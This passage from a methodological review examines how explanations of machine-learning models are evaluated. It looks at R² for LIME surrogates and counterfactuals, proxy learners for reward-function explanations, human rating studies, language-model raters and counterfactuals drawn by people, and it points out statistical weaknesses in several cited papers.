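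### Flexible surrogates

A more flexible surrogate can raise R² without explaining more. In *Comparative Analysis of Surrogate Model Architectures for LIME for Intrusion Detection Enhancement*, Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene explained classifiers that detect attacks in network traffic. They replaced LIME's usual linear surrogate, ridge regression, with a decision tree or a random forest, which averages many trees. For each of four classifiers, they explained one case from each of three classes. They sampled the altered copies from five distributions and repeated each explanation 30 times with 5,000 copies. Their printed formula for R² leaves out the weights.

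The decision tree reached an R² of about 1.000 for all four classifiers under three of the distributions. The random forest often exceeded 0.90. Ridge regression sometimes fell below 0.20, and its R² was 0.047 for the XGBoost classifier when the copies came from a bell curve. Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene conclude that tree surrogates give more faithful explanations.

The surrogate trees probably imitate these classifiers better, since three of the four classifiers consist of trees. But a tree that keeps splitting until each copy has its own leaf will reproduce all 5,000 outputs, even if the outputs are random numbers. The paper mentions neither a limit on the depth of the surrogate trees nor a separate set of copies for computing R², so some of the near-perfect scores may come from memorisation.

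The study's stability results show that a surrogate with a nearly perfect R² can still give noticeably different explanations of the same prediction in different runs. For a decision-tree classifier and copies drawn from a bell curve, the tree surrogate's R² was about 1.000, but the lists of its ten most important features in different runs had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.71. Jaccard similarity is the number of features that two lists share divided by the number that appear in either, so a value of 0.71 means that two lists of ten share about eight.

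A surrogate that fits better can also be harder to understand. In the loan example, a tree has to approximate the lender's diagonal boundary with a staircase of separate income and debt limits. Adding steps can bring its R² arbitrarily close to 1, but the linear surrogate conveys the actual rule in two coefficients, even though its R² is at most 0.64. Using the lender's model as its own surrogate would give an R² of exactly 1 without explaining anything. R² comparisons are fairer between surrogates that are about equally easy to read.

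Bacevicius and Paulauskaite-Taraseviciene also report cosine similarity, which they say shows whether the surrogate follows the trend in the outputs. Ridge regression sometimes scored 0.95 or more. But cosine similarity is high for almost any two lists of positive numbers. In the example with four outputs, the constant prediction of 0.5 scores 0.91 and the reversed predictions score 0.67, so a score of 0.95 is weak evidence that a surrogate has captured anything.

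### Why one counterfactual has no R²

According to candidate C, the refused applicant would have been approved with an income of 5. This is one input with one output, but R² needs outputs that differ, because otherwise its denominator is zero. Adding the original application gives two points, but a straight line passes through any two points, so every counterfactual that changed the output would score 1.

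C doesn't predict the decision on any other application either. One reader may conclude from C that the lender requires an income of at least 5, and another that it requires an income at least 3 above the debt. For an applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 4, the first reader would predict approval and the second would correctly predict refusal. A score for their predictions therefore depends on the reader as well as on the counterfactual.

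An evaluator can still compute R² over many counterfactuals if each has a requested output to compare with the output it achieved, or if a learner uses the counterfactuals to make predictions. There doesn't seem to be an agreed R² score for either case.

### Requested and achieved outputs

Some methods let the user choose how far the output should move. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, train an image generator that takes a photograph $x$ and a requested change $\delta$ in the classifier's probability. It returns an image $x_\delta$ that should satisfy

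$$f(x_\delta)\approx f(x)+\delta$$

Increasing $\delta$ step by step produces a series of images that crosses the decision boundary. Training penalizes the generator for any gap between the requested and achieved probabilities, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Other penalties keep the images realistic and make the changes reversible.

Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, extend this to several series for each image. For a classifier of skin lesions, one series might enlarge the lesion and another might make its border jagged. The user requests a probability $\alpha$ and a concept $k$, and the generator produces an image $\bar x$ with $f(\bar x)\approx\alpha$ by changing only that concept. The loss for missing the request is

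$$-\alpha\log f(\bar x)-(1-\alpha)\log\bigl(1-f(\bar x)\bigr)$$

which is smallest when $f(\bar x)=\alpha$. (The printed formula lacks the minus signs, and minimising it as printed would push the output towards 0 or 1.)

With $a_i$ as the requested outputs and $x'_i$ as the counterfactuals, a natural R² for such a method would be

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_i\bigl(f(x'_i)-a_i\bigr)^2}{\sum_i(a_i-\bar a)^2}$$

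Anyone reporting R² would have to say which values are used in the denominator. Suppose a user requests outputs of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the generator achieves 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. R² is 0.7 if the denominator measures the spread of the requested outputs, but −0.2 if it measures the spread of the achieved ones. The correlation between requested and achieved outputs is 1, even though the achieved outputs span only half the requested range.

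A method that changes nothing can also get a positive R² when requests depend on the original prediction. In the benchmark by Furman and colleagues, each regression request was the original prediction plus 0.2. If the original predictions were spread evenly from 0 to 0.8, a method that returned every input unchanged would get an R² of 0.25 and a perfect correlation. Computing R² from the requested and achieved changes instead fixes this for progressive exaggeration, where $\delta$ varies. It can't be done for the benchmark, because every requested change is the same and the denominator of R² would be zero.

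R² between requested and resulting probabilities measures only validity, though in finer detail. Even a series of adversarial examples could get a perfect score by producing every requested probability exactly. R² also doesn't measure whether several series for the same image show different things. Ghandeharioun and colleagues address this during training with a second network, which receives an image before and after a change and has to identify the concept that changed. They want distinct series because a single one may not reveal a classifier's flaws, such as treating surgical markings on the skin as a sign of melanoma.

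### Teaching a network with counterfactuals

A proxy learner is a model that learns from explanations in place of a human reader and then tries to predict the explained model's outputs. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) used one in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* to test explanations of a reward function. A reward function scores what a reinforcement learning agent does, and the agent learns to get high scores. A program can infer a reward function from demonstrations, but it may get people's intentions wrong, and Wehner and colleagues wanted explanations that would help people notice these mistakes.

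Their test took place in a simulated burning building, laid out as a grid, where a player rescues seven people and reduces the fire. A program inferred a reward function from 1,000 expert demonstrations. Each explanation shows a stretch of the agent's play and an alternative that starts from the same situation but continues with different actions, together with the average reward for each. Wehner and colleagues score an explanation on six criteria:

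| Criterion | What they calculate | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Absolute difference between the two rewards | higher |
| Proximity | Distance between the situations and actions in the two stretches | smaller |
| Diversity | Difference from earlier explanations in length, starting time and whether the alternative earns more or less | higher |
| State importance | How strongly the agent prefers some actions over others at the starting point | higher |
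| Realism | Reward of the alternative minus reward of the original | higher |
| Sparsity | Combined length of the two stretches | smaller |

Validity and realism have unusual meanings here. Validity grows with the difference in reward between the original and the alternative, with no target to reach. Wehner and colleagues judge realism by the alternative's reward instead of comparing the alternative with data. They reason that an agent trained on the reward function would tend to do things that earn high rewards, so they count a high-reward alternative as likely. An alternative that earns much more than the original therefore scores well on both criteria.

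They rescale each criterion to run from 0 to 1 and add them up with weights. Three generators then produce the explanations:

- Monte Carlo Trajectory Optimization builds the alternative one action at a time. It tries out random continuations and favours the actions that lead to the highest weighted total.
- Deviate and Continue departs from the original play three times and then lets the trained agent carry on. It repeats this from every starting point and keeps the best result.
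- The random baseline picks a starting point and all the actions by chance.

With 1,000 explanations per generator and randomly drawn weights, the results were:

| Generator | Average weighted total | Seconds per explanation | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 1.44 | 14.86 | 2.8 |
| Deviate and Continue | 1.32 | 5.46 | 5.0 |
| Random | 1.10 | 0.04 | 7.4 |

The proxy learner was a four-layer neural network. It received 46 hand-made features of each stretch, such as the average distance from an object, and trained on 800 explanations from one generator. It had to predict the average reward for each stretch and the difference between the two averages. Wehner and colleagues trained ten networks per generator and tested them all on the same 600 unseen explanations, drawn from all three generators. They measured success by the Pearson correlation between the network's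 predictions and the true rewards.

The networks that learned from the Monte Carlo explanations did best. Those that learned from Deviate and Continue explanations did significantly worse, and those that learned from random explanations did far worse. The weighted totals ranked the generators in the same order, which is some evidence that the six criteria together capture something a learner can use.

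But no correlation was higher than 0.60. Squaring this gives 0.36, so even after the best straight-line correction, the predictions would account for at most 36% of the variation in the rewards. R² for the uncorrected predictions can't be higher than that and could be negative. Wehner and colleagues suggest several reasons for the low correlations, including too few explanations, information lost in the 46 features, and a noisy reward function that often scored similar situations differently. Training a network on the same features with far more data would have shown how much of the shortfall was due to the explanations.

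Their choice of correlation over R² makes sense for rewards. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, leaves the reward function essentially the same, so a learner that gets only the scale wrong has still understood it. Correlation ignores these differences. It also keeps its sign, so a learner that has the rewards backwards gets −1, which squaring would turn into a perfect score. Correlation would be too lenient for a loan model, because errors of scale can change the predicted decision. If a lender approves at a probability of 0.55, an applicant at 0.6 gets the loan, but the compressed predictions in the first example put the same applicant at 0.5 and wrongly predict a refusal.

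### Which criteria helped the learner

Wehner and colleagues tested whether giving a criterion more weight went with better predictions. They drew 30 random sets of weights. For each set, they generated 1,000 Monte Carlo explanations and trained new networks on 800 of them. Validity had the strongest link to better predictions on both tasks. Realism, proximity, diversity and state importance had moderate links, while sparsity had almost none, or a slightly negative one.

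Wehner and colleagues think that validity helps because larger differences in reward give the network a wider range of examples to learn from. This is plausible because a slope is easier to estimate from points that lie far apart. But spread-out training data would then help in general, and the benefit might not depend on the counterfactual format. Each of the 800 explanations contains two stretches, so a comparison with 1,600 well-chosen single stretches and their rewards would help to separate the effect of the spread from the effect of the format.

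The evidence on the other criteria is thin. With 30 sets of weights, a rank correlation must be at least about 0.36 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. The most successful set also fits the general pattern poorly. It weighted validity and proximity at 0.98 each, as expected, but sparsity at 0.85 and realism at only 0.30. Wehner and colleagues say the high weight on sparsity might be a fluke.

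They also warn against concluding that people don't need short explanations. A network can process 46 features at once, but a person can compare only a few and would not read 800 explanations before making a prediction. The study covers one reward function in one small simulated building, so it is unclear whether validity would matter most elsewhere.

### Comparing proxy learners with people

Chen, Johnson and colleagues, in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, compared proxy learners with people on three tasks. In one, the learner sees a case, the model's prediction and an explanation, and has to say whether raising a particular feature would raise the prediction. They tested explanations from LIME, SHAP and a generalised additive model (GAM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. Twenty people recruited online tried each type of explanation, with 15 practice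 cases and 15 test cases. The table shows the share of correct answers:

| Explanation | Network, 16 training cases | Network, 1,000 training cases | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| GAM | 53.5% | 63.5% | 45.7% |
| None | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The network correctly identified LIME as the only explanation that clearly helped people. It did not predict well how much LIME would help, since people were about 25 percentage points less accurate than a network with a similar amount of practice. The order of the other three rows means little, because it reverses between 16 and 1,000 training cases and the differences among people were not statistically significant.

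The results were similar for the other two tasks. When the task was to predict the model's output, both networks and people did best with LIME, next best with another method, Anchors, and worst with no explanation. When the task was to detect a fault in the training data, SHAP and GAM helped both groups much more than LIME did. With SHAP, the network found the fault every time when given 1,000 data points per question, while people were right 67% of the time.

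Chen and colleagues recommend using proxy learners to choose which explanations to test on people, and considering only large differences. This also seems a reasonable use for the networks in the reward study. The gap between Monte Carlo and random explanations is large enough to justify a trial with human readers, but the trial's outcome can't be predicted from Chen and colleagues' results, because they tested no counterfactual explanations.

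## Whether the scores match human judgement

One way to check a computed score is to show people the same counterfactuals and ask what they think of them. Liedeker and colleagues did this in March 2026 for three models that predicted whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease.

### Computed metrics and people's ratings

They generated the counterfactuals with Van Looveren and Klaise's prototype method and computed seven metrics for each one. Four were familiar: the number of changed features, the L1 distance from the original, the average distance to the five nearest training examples, and an oracle score, which here multiplies two models' probabilities for the target class. The other three were:

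- Diversity is how independent the changed features are of one another in the data.
- The trust score is the distance to the nearest other class divided by the distance to the predicted class.
- Completeness takes the five features that SHAP considers most important and measures how much of their importance belongs to features that changed.

Liedeker and colleagues grouped the counterfactuals by their metric values and drew from every group to cover the whole range. The sample contained 30 for mushrooms, 30 for obesity and all 25 valid ones for heart disease. Each of the 167 participants rated 12 counterfactuals, so about 24 people rated each one. Participants said whether the model's prediction seemed accurate and whether the explanation was understandable, plausible, sufficiently detailed and satisfying. The five ratings were correlated, so the researchers also averaged them into a combined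 quality score.

Across all 85 explanations, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined score, at 0.307. The trust score therefore accounts for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The correlations for the other six metrics were between −0.1 and 0.1.

Pooling the datasets hides opposite patterns. For mushrooms, the number of changes, both distances and diversity correlated negatively with several ratings, from −0.38 to −0.64. For obesity, the correlations were mostly positive, and those for diversity, the trust score and completeness reached 0.37 to 0.52. The opposite correlations for diversity cancel out when the datasets are pooled. For heart disease, no correlation was significant.

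Some of this variation is probably chance. With 42 correlations per dataset, about two would pass the usual 5% significance test even if no metric were related to human judgement. With 25 to 30 explanations, sampling error alone would make a correlation near zero vary between datasets with a standard deviation of just under 0.2. The actual standard deviation averaged 0.31, so chance doesn't seem to explain all of the variation. Liedeker and colleagues suggest that the number of classes may matter, because the obesity model has seven and the other two models have two each.

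They conclude that people preferred fewer and smaller changes for mushrooms and more informative explanations for obesity. This may be the wrong way round, because their questionnaire codes "Definitely Yes" as 1 and "Definitely No" as 4. A low number is therefore a good rating, and a negative correlation would mean that people preferred more changes. Their reading is correct if they reversed the scale before computing the correlations, but they don't mention doing so. The average ratings they print look unreversed, because understandability has the lowest average, at 1.87, and is usually one of the easier qualities to achieve. The signs of the correlations differ between datasets under either coding, but it is unclear which group preferred what.

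### Predicting the ratings from several metrics

Seven metrics might predict ratings together even if none does so alone. Liedeker and colleagues therefore tried all 127 combinations of one or more metrics. They fitted several types of model to four-fifths of the explanations in a dataset, predicted the ratings of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every explanation had been in the test set. The table shows the average R² over all combinations, datasets and types of rating. The last column is one minus R².

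| Model | Average R² | Squared error relative to the mean |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | −0.474 | 1.47 |
| Nearest neighbours | −0.887 | 1.89 |
| Linear regression | −1.253 | 2.25 |
| XGBoost | −1.874 | 2.87 |

A negative R² here means that the predictions for new explanations had larger errors than predicting the mean rating would have. It doesn't mean that explanations with better metrics got worse ratings. A linear regression can't have a negative R² on the data used to fit it, but it can on new data if it has fitted noise.

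The averages are also about what useless metrics would produce. R² compares a model's predictions with the mean of the held-out ratings, which nobody can know in advance. Suppose five held-out explanations have an average rating of 2.3 and the other 20 have an average of 2.1. Predicting 2.1 for all five is sensible, but it gives a negative R². If the ratings follow a bell curve and R² is averaged over the five test sets, as is common, always predicting the training mean would score about −0.49 on datasets of this size. Linear regressions on random numbers would average about −1.0 over the 127 combinations. The random forests therefore did about as well as a model that didn't use the metrics, and the linear regressions did slightly worse than regressions on random numbers.

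Liedeker and colleagues describe one case in detail, satisfaction with the heart-disease explanations. The random forest had a positive R² for 95 of the 127 metric combinations, with an average of 0.067. The best combination used three metrics and reached 0.33. They call the case representative, but its average is far above the random forests' overall average. The 0.33 is the highest of 127 attempts on the same 25 explanations, so it would probably be lower on new ones.

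Using more than three or four metrics made the predictions worse. Liedeker and colleagues take this as a sign that the metrics don't complement one another. But each model was trained on only 20 to 24 explanations, and in a sample that small, even a somewhat relevant metric can add more noise than information. With a larger sample, the extra metrics might improve the predictions.

The study was large enough to detect only strong relationships. The researchers calculated that it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 or an R² of 0.40. Detecting an R² of 0.15 would have taken about 89 explanations per dataset. They argue that this sensitivity is sufficient, because a metric has to agree closely with people before it can replace them. That seems right for judging whether a metric can replace people, but it leaves open whether some metrics are weakly useful.

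There was also little variation to predict, since the combined scores had a standard deviation of only 0.22 on a scale from 1 to 4. This may be because a single method generated all the explanations and every one was valid. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, the average of 24 ratings would have a standard error of 0.16, and more than half of the variance in the combined scores would be noise that no metric could predict. A comparison that included some clearly bad explanations would be an easier test for the metrics, and might be more relevant to choosing between methods. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so a doctor might rate the heart-disease explanations differently.

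### Predicting satisfaction from other ratings

*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) reports much better predictions. In the study, 206 people rated 30 written scenarios, and the researchers analysed the answers of 196 after excluding those who failed several quality checks. In one scenario, a 31-year-old woman who works 20 hours a week and left education after high school is told that a bachelor's degree would have given her an above-average income. Each person rated every scenario for overall satisfaction and for seven other qualities, including feasibility (whether the changes are realistic), trust (whether they would bring about the outcome) and completeness (whether the explanation is sufficient).

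A linear regression on the seven qualities accounted for about 76% of the variance in satisfaction. Feasibility and trust had the most influence. Each extra point on either six-point scale was associated with about 0.36 points more satisfaction if the other ratings stayed the same. Without these two, the other five qualities still accounted for 58% of the variance, and completeness became the strongest predictor.

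Ratings of the same scenario by different people resemble one another, so a random division of the data lets a model see other people's ratings of the scenarios in the test set. Domnich and colleagues therefore also tested their models on scenarios that were absent from the training data:

| Model | R², random division | R², new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.737 | 0.721 |
| Random forest | 0.738 | 0.721 |
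| Decision tree | 0.755 | 0.549 |

The linear regression and the random forest did almost as well on new scenarios as on the random division, so their success doesn't come from memorising scenarios. The decision tree did best on the random division and worst on new scenarios, which suggests that it had partly memorised the scenarios it was trained on. The same people rated both sets, so the test doesn't show whether another group would weigh the qualities the same way.

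These results don't contradict those of Liedeker and colleagues, because the predictors are different. Domnich and colleagues predict a person's satisfaction from other ratings that the same person gave the same scenario. Someone who is in a generous mood, or who likes the explanation, will tend to rate all its qualities highly. A high R² is also partly a result of overlap between the questions. The satisfaction item asks whether the scenario "effectively explains how to reach a different outcome", and the trust item asks whether the changes would bring about the desired outcome.

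None of this is in the data used to compute a metric. In the loan example, candidate C has an L1 distance of 2 for every applicant with the same income and debt. One of them may be expecting a promotion and find €20,000 more income feasible, while another may find it absurd. This difference affects feasibility, and through it satisfaction, but not the computed distance.

The scenarios also varied much more than the explanations in the study by Liedeker and colleagues. Domnich and colleagues used the output of real algorithms but altered some of it to include obviously good and bad advice. Average satisfaction ranged from 1.40 to 5.21 on a scale from 1 to 6. Relative to the length of the scale, the standard deviation was more than twice as large as in the other study.

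Neither study tested whether a computed metric can predict feasibility ratings, which would connect their findings. None of the seven metrics used by Liedeker and colleagues measures actionability, and they suggest investigating it. A good measure of how hard each change is might predict satisfaction better than distance does, but this still needs to be tested.

Domnich and colleagues also conclude that complexity is largely independent of satisfaction, so a more detailed explanation need not be less satisfying. Their analysis is a poor test of this because people rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal. If both extremes are unsatisfying, a straight-line fit will show almost no relationship, however strong the real one is. Their plots show that satisfied ratings cluster near 0 and dissatisfied ones are more common at the extremes. Analysing the distance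 from 0 would better test whether people want sparse explanations.

### Language models as raters

A language model might be able to imitate people's ratings even if they can't be calculated from the usual metrics. Domnich, Välja and colleagues (2025) tested this on the same 30 scenarios in *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*. They averaged the 196 people's ratings of each quality and sorted the averages into low, medium and high. The models had to choose the right category for each of the 240 combinations of scenario and quality. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

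Without any training on the ratings, the best model, GPT-4, got 63% right. The researchers then trained two sizes of Llama model on 80% of the ratings, and both reached 85% on the rest. But this test set contained scenarios that the models had already seen with ratings for other qualities. Since those ratings resemble one another, a model could do well by learning which scenarios people liked. With six whole scenarios held out, the best trained model, Llama 3 70B, got 81% right. Its accuracy on these scenarios varied a lot between qualities:

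| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability | 92% | 100% |
| Fairness | 67% | 100% |
| Satisfaction | 50% | 88% |
| Consistency | 83% | 88% |
| Complexity | 42% | 83% |
| Completeness | 33% | 75% |
| Feasibility | 54% | 67% |
| Trust | 50% | 50% |

The perfect score for understandability was easier to achieve because the researchers deliberately worded every scenario clearly. No scenario averaged below 3.92 out of 6, so "low" was never the right answer. The model did worst on trust and feasibility, the two qualities that best predicted satisfaction. It still did well on satisfaction, and after training it never labelled a low rating as high or a high rating as low.

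All these percentages come from six scenarios that the researchers picked by hand, so a single scenario judged differently can change a quality's accuracy by 17 percentage points. Some of the scenarios also give advice that almost anyone would reject, such as changing one's age. Telling these apart from sensible advice is easier than comparing two good methods, whose explanations might all fall into the medium category. A benchmark would need finer distinctions, and the study doesn't test whether the models can make them.

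An average can also describe an individual reader poorly. The researchers trained a separate model to imitate each of four participants with different rating habits. The models matched three participants' ratings in 87% to 90% of cases, but the fourth's in only 66%. Four people are too few to show how common such readers are.

Domnich, Välja and colleagues warn that developers might optimise explanations for the language model's ratings instead of for people, and they recommend using language models alongside human raters. The models they tested date from 2023 and 2024, so newer ones may predict human ratings more accurately. Even so, those predictions would be useful only if an evaluator wants to know how people would rate an explanation.

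### Ratings and understanding

A reader can like an explanation without learning anything from it. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested understanding by asking 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics to predict what a model would do. They used two models, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000.

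Hase and Bansal ran two kinds of test. In forward simulation, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output for new inputs. They repeated the task after studying the same examples with explanations added. In counterfactual simulation, students saw an input, the model's prediction and an altered version of the input, and predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. Half of the alterations changed the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal also chose inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, so students couldn't succeed by working out the true answer.

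One of the five types of explanation was a counterfactual. The program looked for the altered input that flipped the prediction with the fewest edits, and showed the last few steps towards it. With these explanations, accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points on the income data and by 2.5 points in the counterfactual simulation test, but neither gain was statistically significant. The only two clear successes were LIME, which raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 points, and explanations based on typical examples, which raised it by 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. With 20 comparisons in the main results, one success would be expected by chance. The students also saw everything twice, so a little of any improvement may have come from practice.

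The students also rated the explanations, but Hase and Bansal found no sign that the ratings predicted how much an explanation helped in counterfactual simulation. Explanations that combined several methods were among the best rated but did not clearly improve anyone's predictions. This weakens the case for judging computed metrics by how well they match ratings, because a metric could match them perfectly and still favour explanations that don't help people predict what a model will do.

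Other studies of what people learn from counterfactuals have had mixed results, according to a review in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues, 2022). Counterfactuals helped people predict the decisions of a simulated app that advises on drink-driving. In a study of insulin advice for diabetics, counterfactuals didn't improve predictions, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. The review also describes a study that divided 20 experts among ten conditions, so two people tested each method.

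### Single values and ranges

Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared ordinary counterfactuals with ones that give ranges. A lender could tell the applicant in the loan example that an income of 5 would have been enough, or that any income between 5 and 6 would have been. They assigned 236 people to receive counterfactuals with single values, counterfactuals with ranges, a list of how important each feature was, or no explanation. The experiment used a model that predicts Dutch house prices, and it had three parts:

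1. In 20 trials, people saw a house, the model's prediction and any explanation, and estimated the true price.
2. In another 20, they saw only the house, and estimated both the true price and the model's prediction.
3. In the last 30, they chose between letting the model estimate the price and doing it themselves.

In the first part, only the people who received ranges made significantly smaller errors than those who received no explanation. In the second part, which most resembles a simulation test, no group was significantly better than another at predicting the model's output. In the third part, people who received ranges chose the model more often than the control group did, but only when they could see all ten features of the house.

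In the task Röber and colleagues set, ranges were better than no explanation, but the evidence does not show that they were better than single values. Ranges reduced the error by 0.164 on the standardised scale, and single values reduced it by 0.123. The p-value for single values implies a standard error of about 0.07, so the gap of 0.04 could easily be chance. Röber and colleagues write that their results clearly show the superiority of ranges, but they also report no significant differences between the types of explanation.

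The effect on reliance is also hard to interpret. The estimated odds of choosing the model were about 54 times as high with ranges, which is so large that many participants may have made the same choice in almost every trial. Choosing the model was usually sensible, because people's own estimates tended to have larger errors. But the model's accuracy never varied, so the experiment can't show whether ranges help people recognise when a model is wrong.

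### Closest or most realistic

The choice between B and D in the loan example depends mainly on whether people learn more from a small change or a realistic one. Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, compared the two in an abstract setting and found that people learned better from the closest counterfactuals than from the realistic ones. Kuhl and colleagues also found no evidence that people could tell the two kinds apart, according to Delaney and colleagues.

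This makes sense if the aim is to work out a model's rule. The closest counterfactual lies on the decision boundary, so a reader who knows it is the closest also knows that any smaller change would have failed. The applicant learns from C that an income of 5 is just enough with a debt of 2. From D, the applicant learns that an income of 6 with a debt of 1.5 would be approved, but not how much of the change was necessary.

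However, the abstract setting may have favoured the closest counterfactuals. People with no experience of a subject can't tell that an example is unrealistic, and they don't have to carry out the suggested changes in real life. An applicant who knows that nobody with an income of 4 has a debt of only 1 might dismiss B, regardless of what it reveals about the lender's rule. The result is good evidence that realism doesn't automatically make an explanation more instructive, but weaker evidence about explanations of loan or medical decisions.

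### Counterfactuals made by people

Delaney and colleagues asked people to make counterfactuals instead of judging them. They showed 42 computer science students 50 handwritten digits that a neural network had misclassified, such as a 5 that it had labelled 3. The students used a pen and an eraser to edit each image so that the program might label it correctly. The researchers also told half of them to make the smallest possible changes. In a pilot study, five more students edited 30 misclassified doodles of objects such as helicopters and pizzas. The researchers averaged the edited versions of each image and compared the result with the counterfactuals that four methods generated.

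People made larger changes than most of the methods. On the digits, the L1 and L2 distances of people's edits were significantly larger than those of Wachter and colleagues' method, the Contrastive Explanation Method and the prototype method. Only REVISE, which uses an image generator, made changes of similar or greater size. Students told to make minimal changes edited less, but still more than the other three methods. For a helicopter the network had misclassified as a mushroom, people drew rotor blades, while the programs made almost invisible changes to a few pixels.

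Averaging the students' drawings can't explain the gap, because the distance from the original to an average image is never larger than the average distance to the individual images. But the students couldn't have made the same changes as the programs. A pen doesn't produce faint speckle, and the editing tool, as Delaney and colleagues describe it, didn't show how the network responded to an edit, so students who didn't know where the decision boundary lay had good reason to go well past it.

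The human-made images can also be used to check the realism scores. If those scores reflect what people consider a good example of a digit, images made by people should score well. The table shows the results for the digits. Confidence is the network's average confidence when parts of it are switched off at random. The last column gives the accuracy of a simple classifier that learns to recognise digits from the images, as a percentage of the accuracy it reaches with typical real examples. Lower is better for IM1, and higher is better for the rest.

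| Source | Confidence | IM1 | Outlier score | Value as training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 50% |
| Prototype method | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49% |
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 43% |
| Contrastive Explanation Method | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 46% |

The human-made images rank first on confidence by a clear margin. They also rank first on IM1, but by a tiny margin, and third on the outlier score, far behind REVISE. On the doodles, REVISE ranks first on both IM1 and the outlier score, although it failed to produce a counterfactual for many of the images. Averaging several people's drawings blurs them, which may have lowered some of their scores. Even so, an evaluator who relied on the outlier score would prefer REVISE's images to the ones people drew, and one who relied on L1 distance would rank the drawings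 below the images from three of the four methods.

Delaney and colleagues conclude that people prefer counterfactuals closer to typical examples of the target class. But their experiment shows what people draw to correct a mistake, which may differ from what helps them understand one. A student who turns an ambiguous 5 into a clear 5 has shown what a 5 should look like, but a reader who wants to know why the network classified the image as a 3 may learn more from the smallest edit that changes the classification. None of the participants had to learn anything from the finished images, so the study doesn't conflict with the finding by Kuhl and colleagues that people learned more from the closest counterfactuals.
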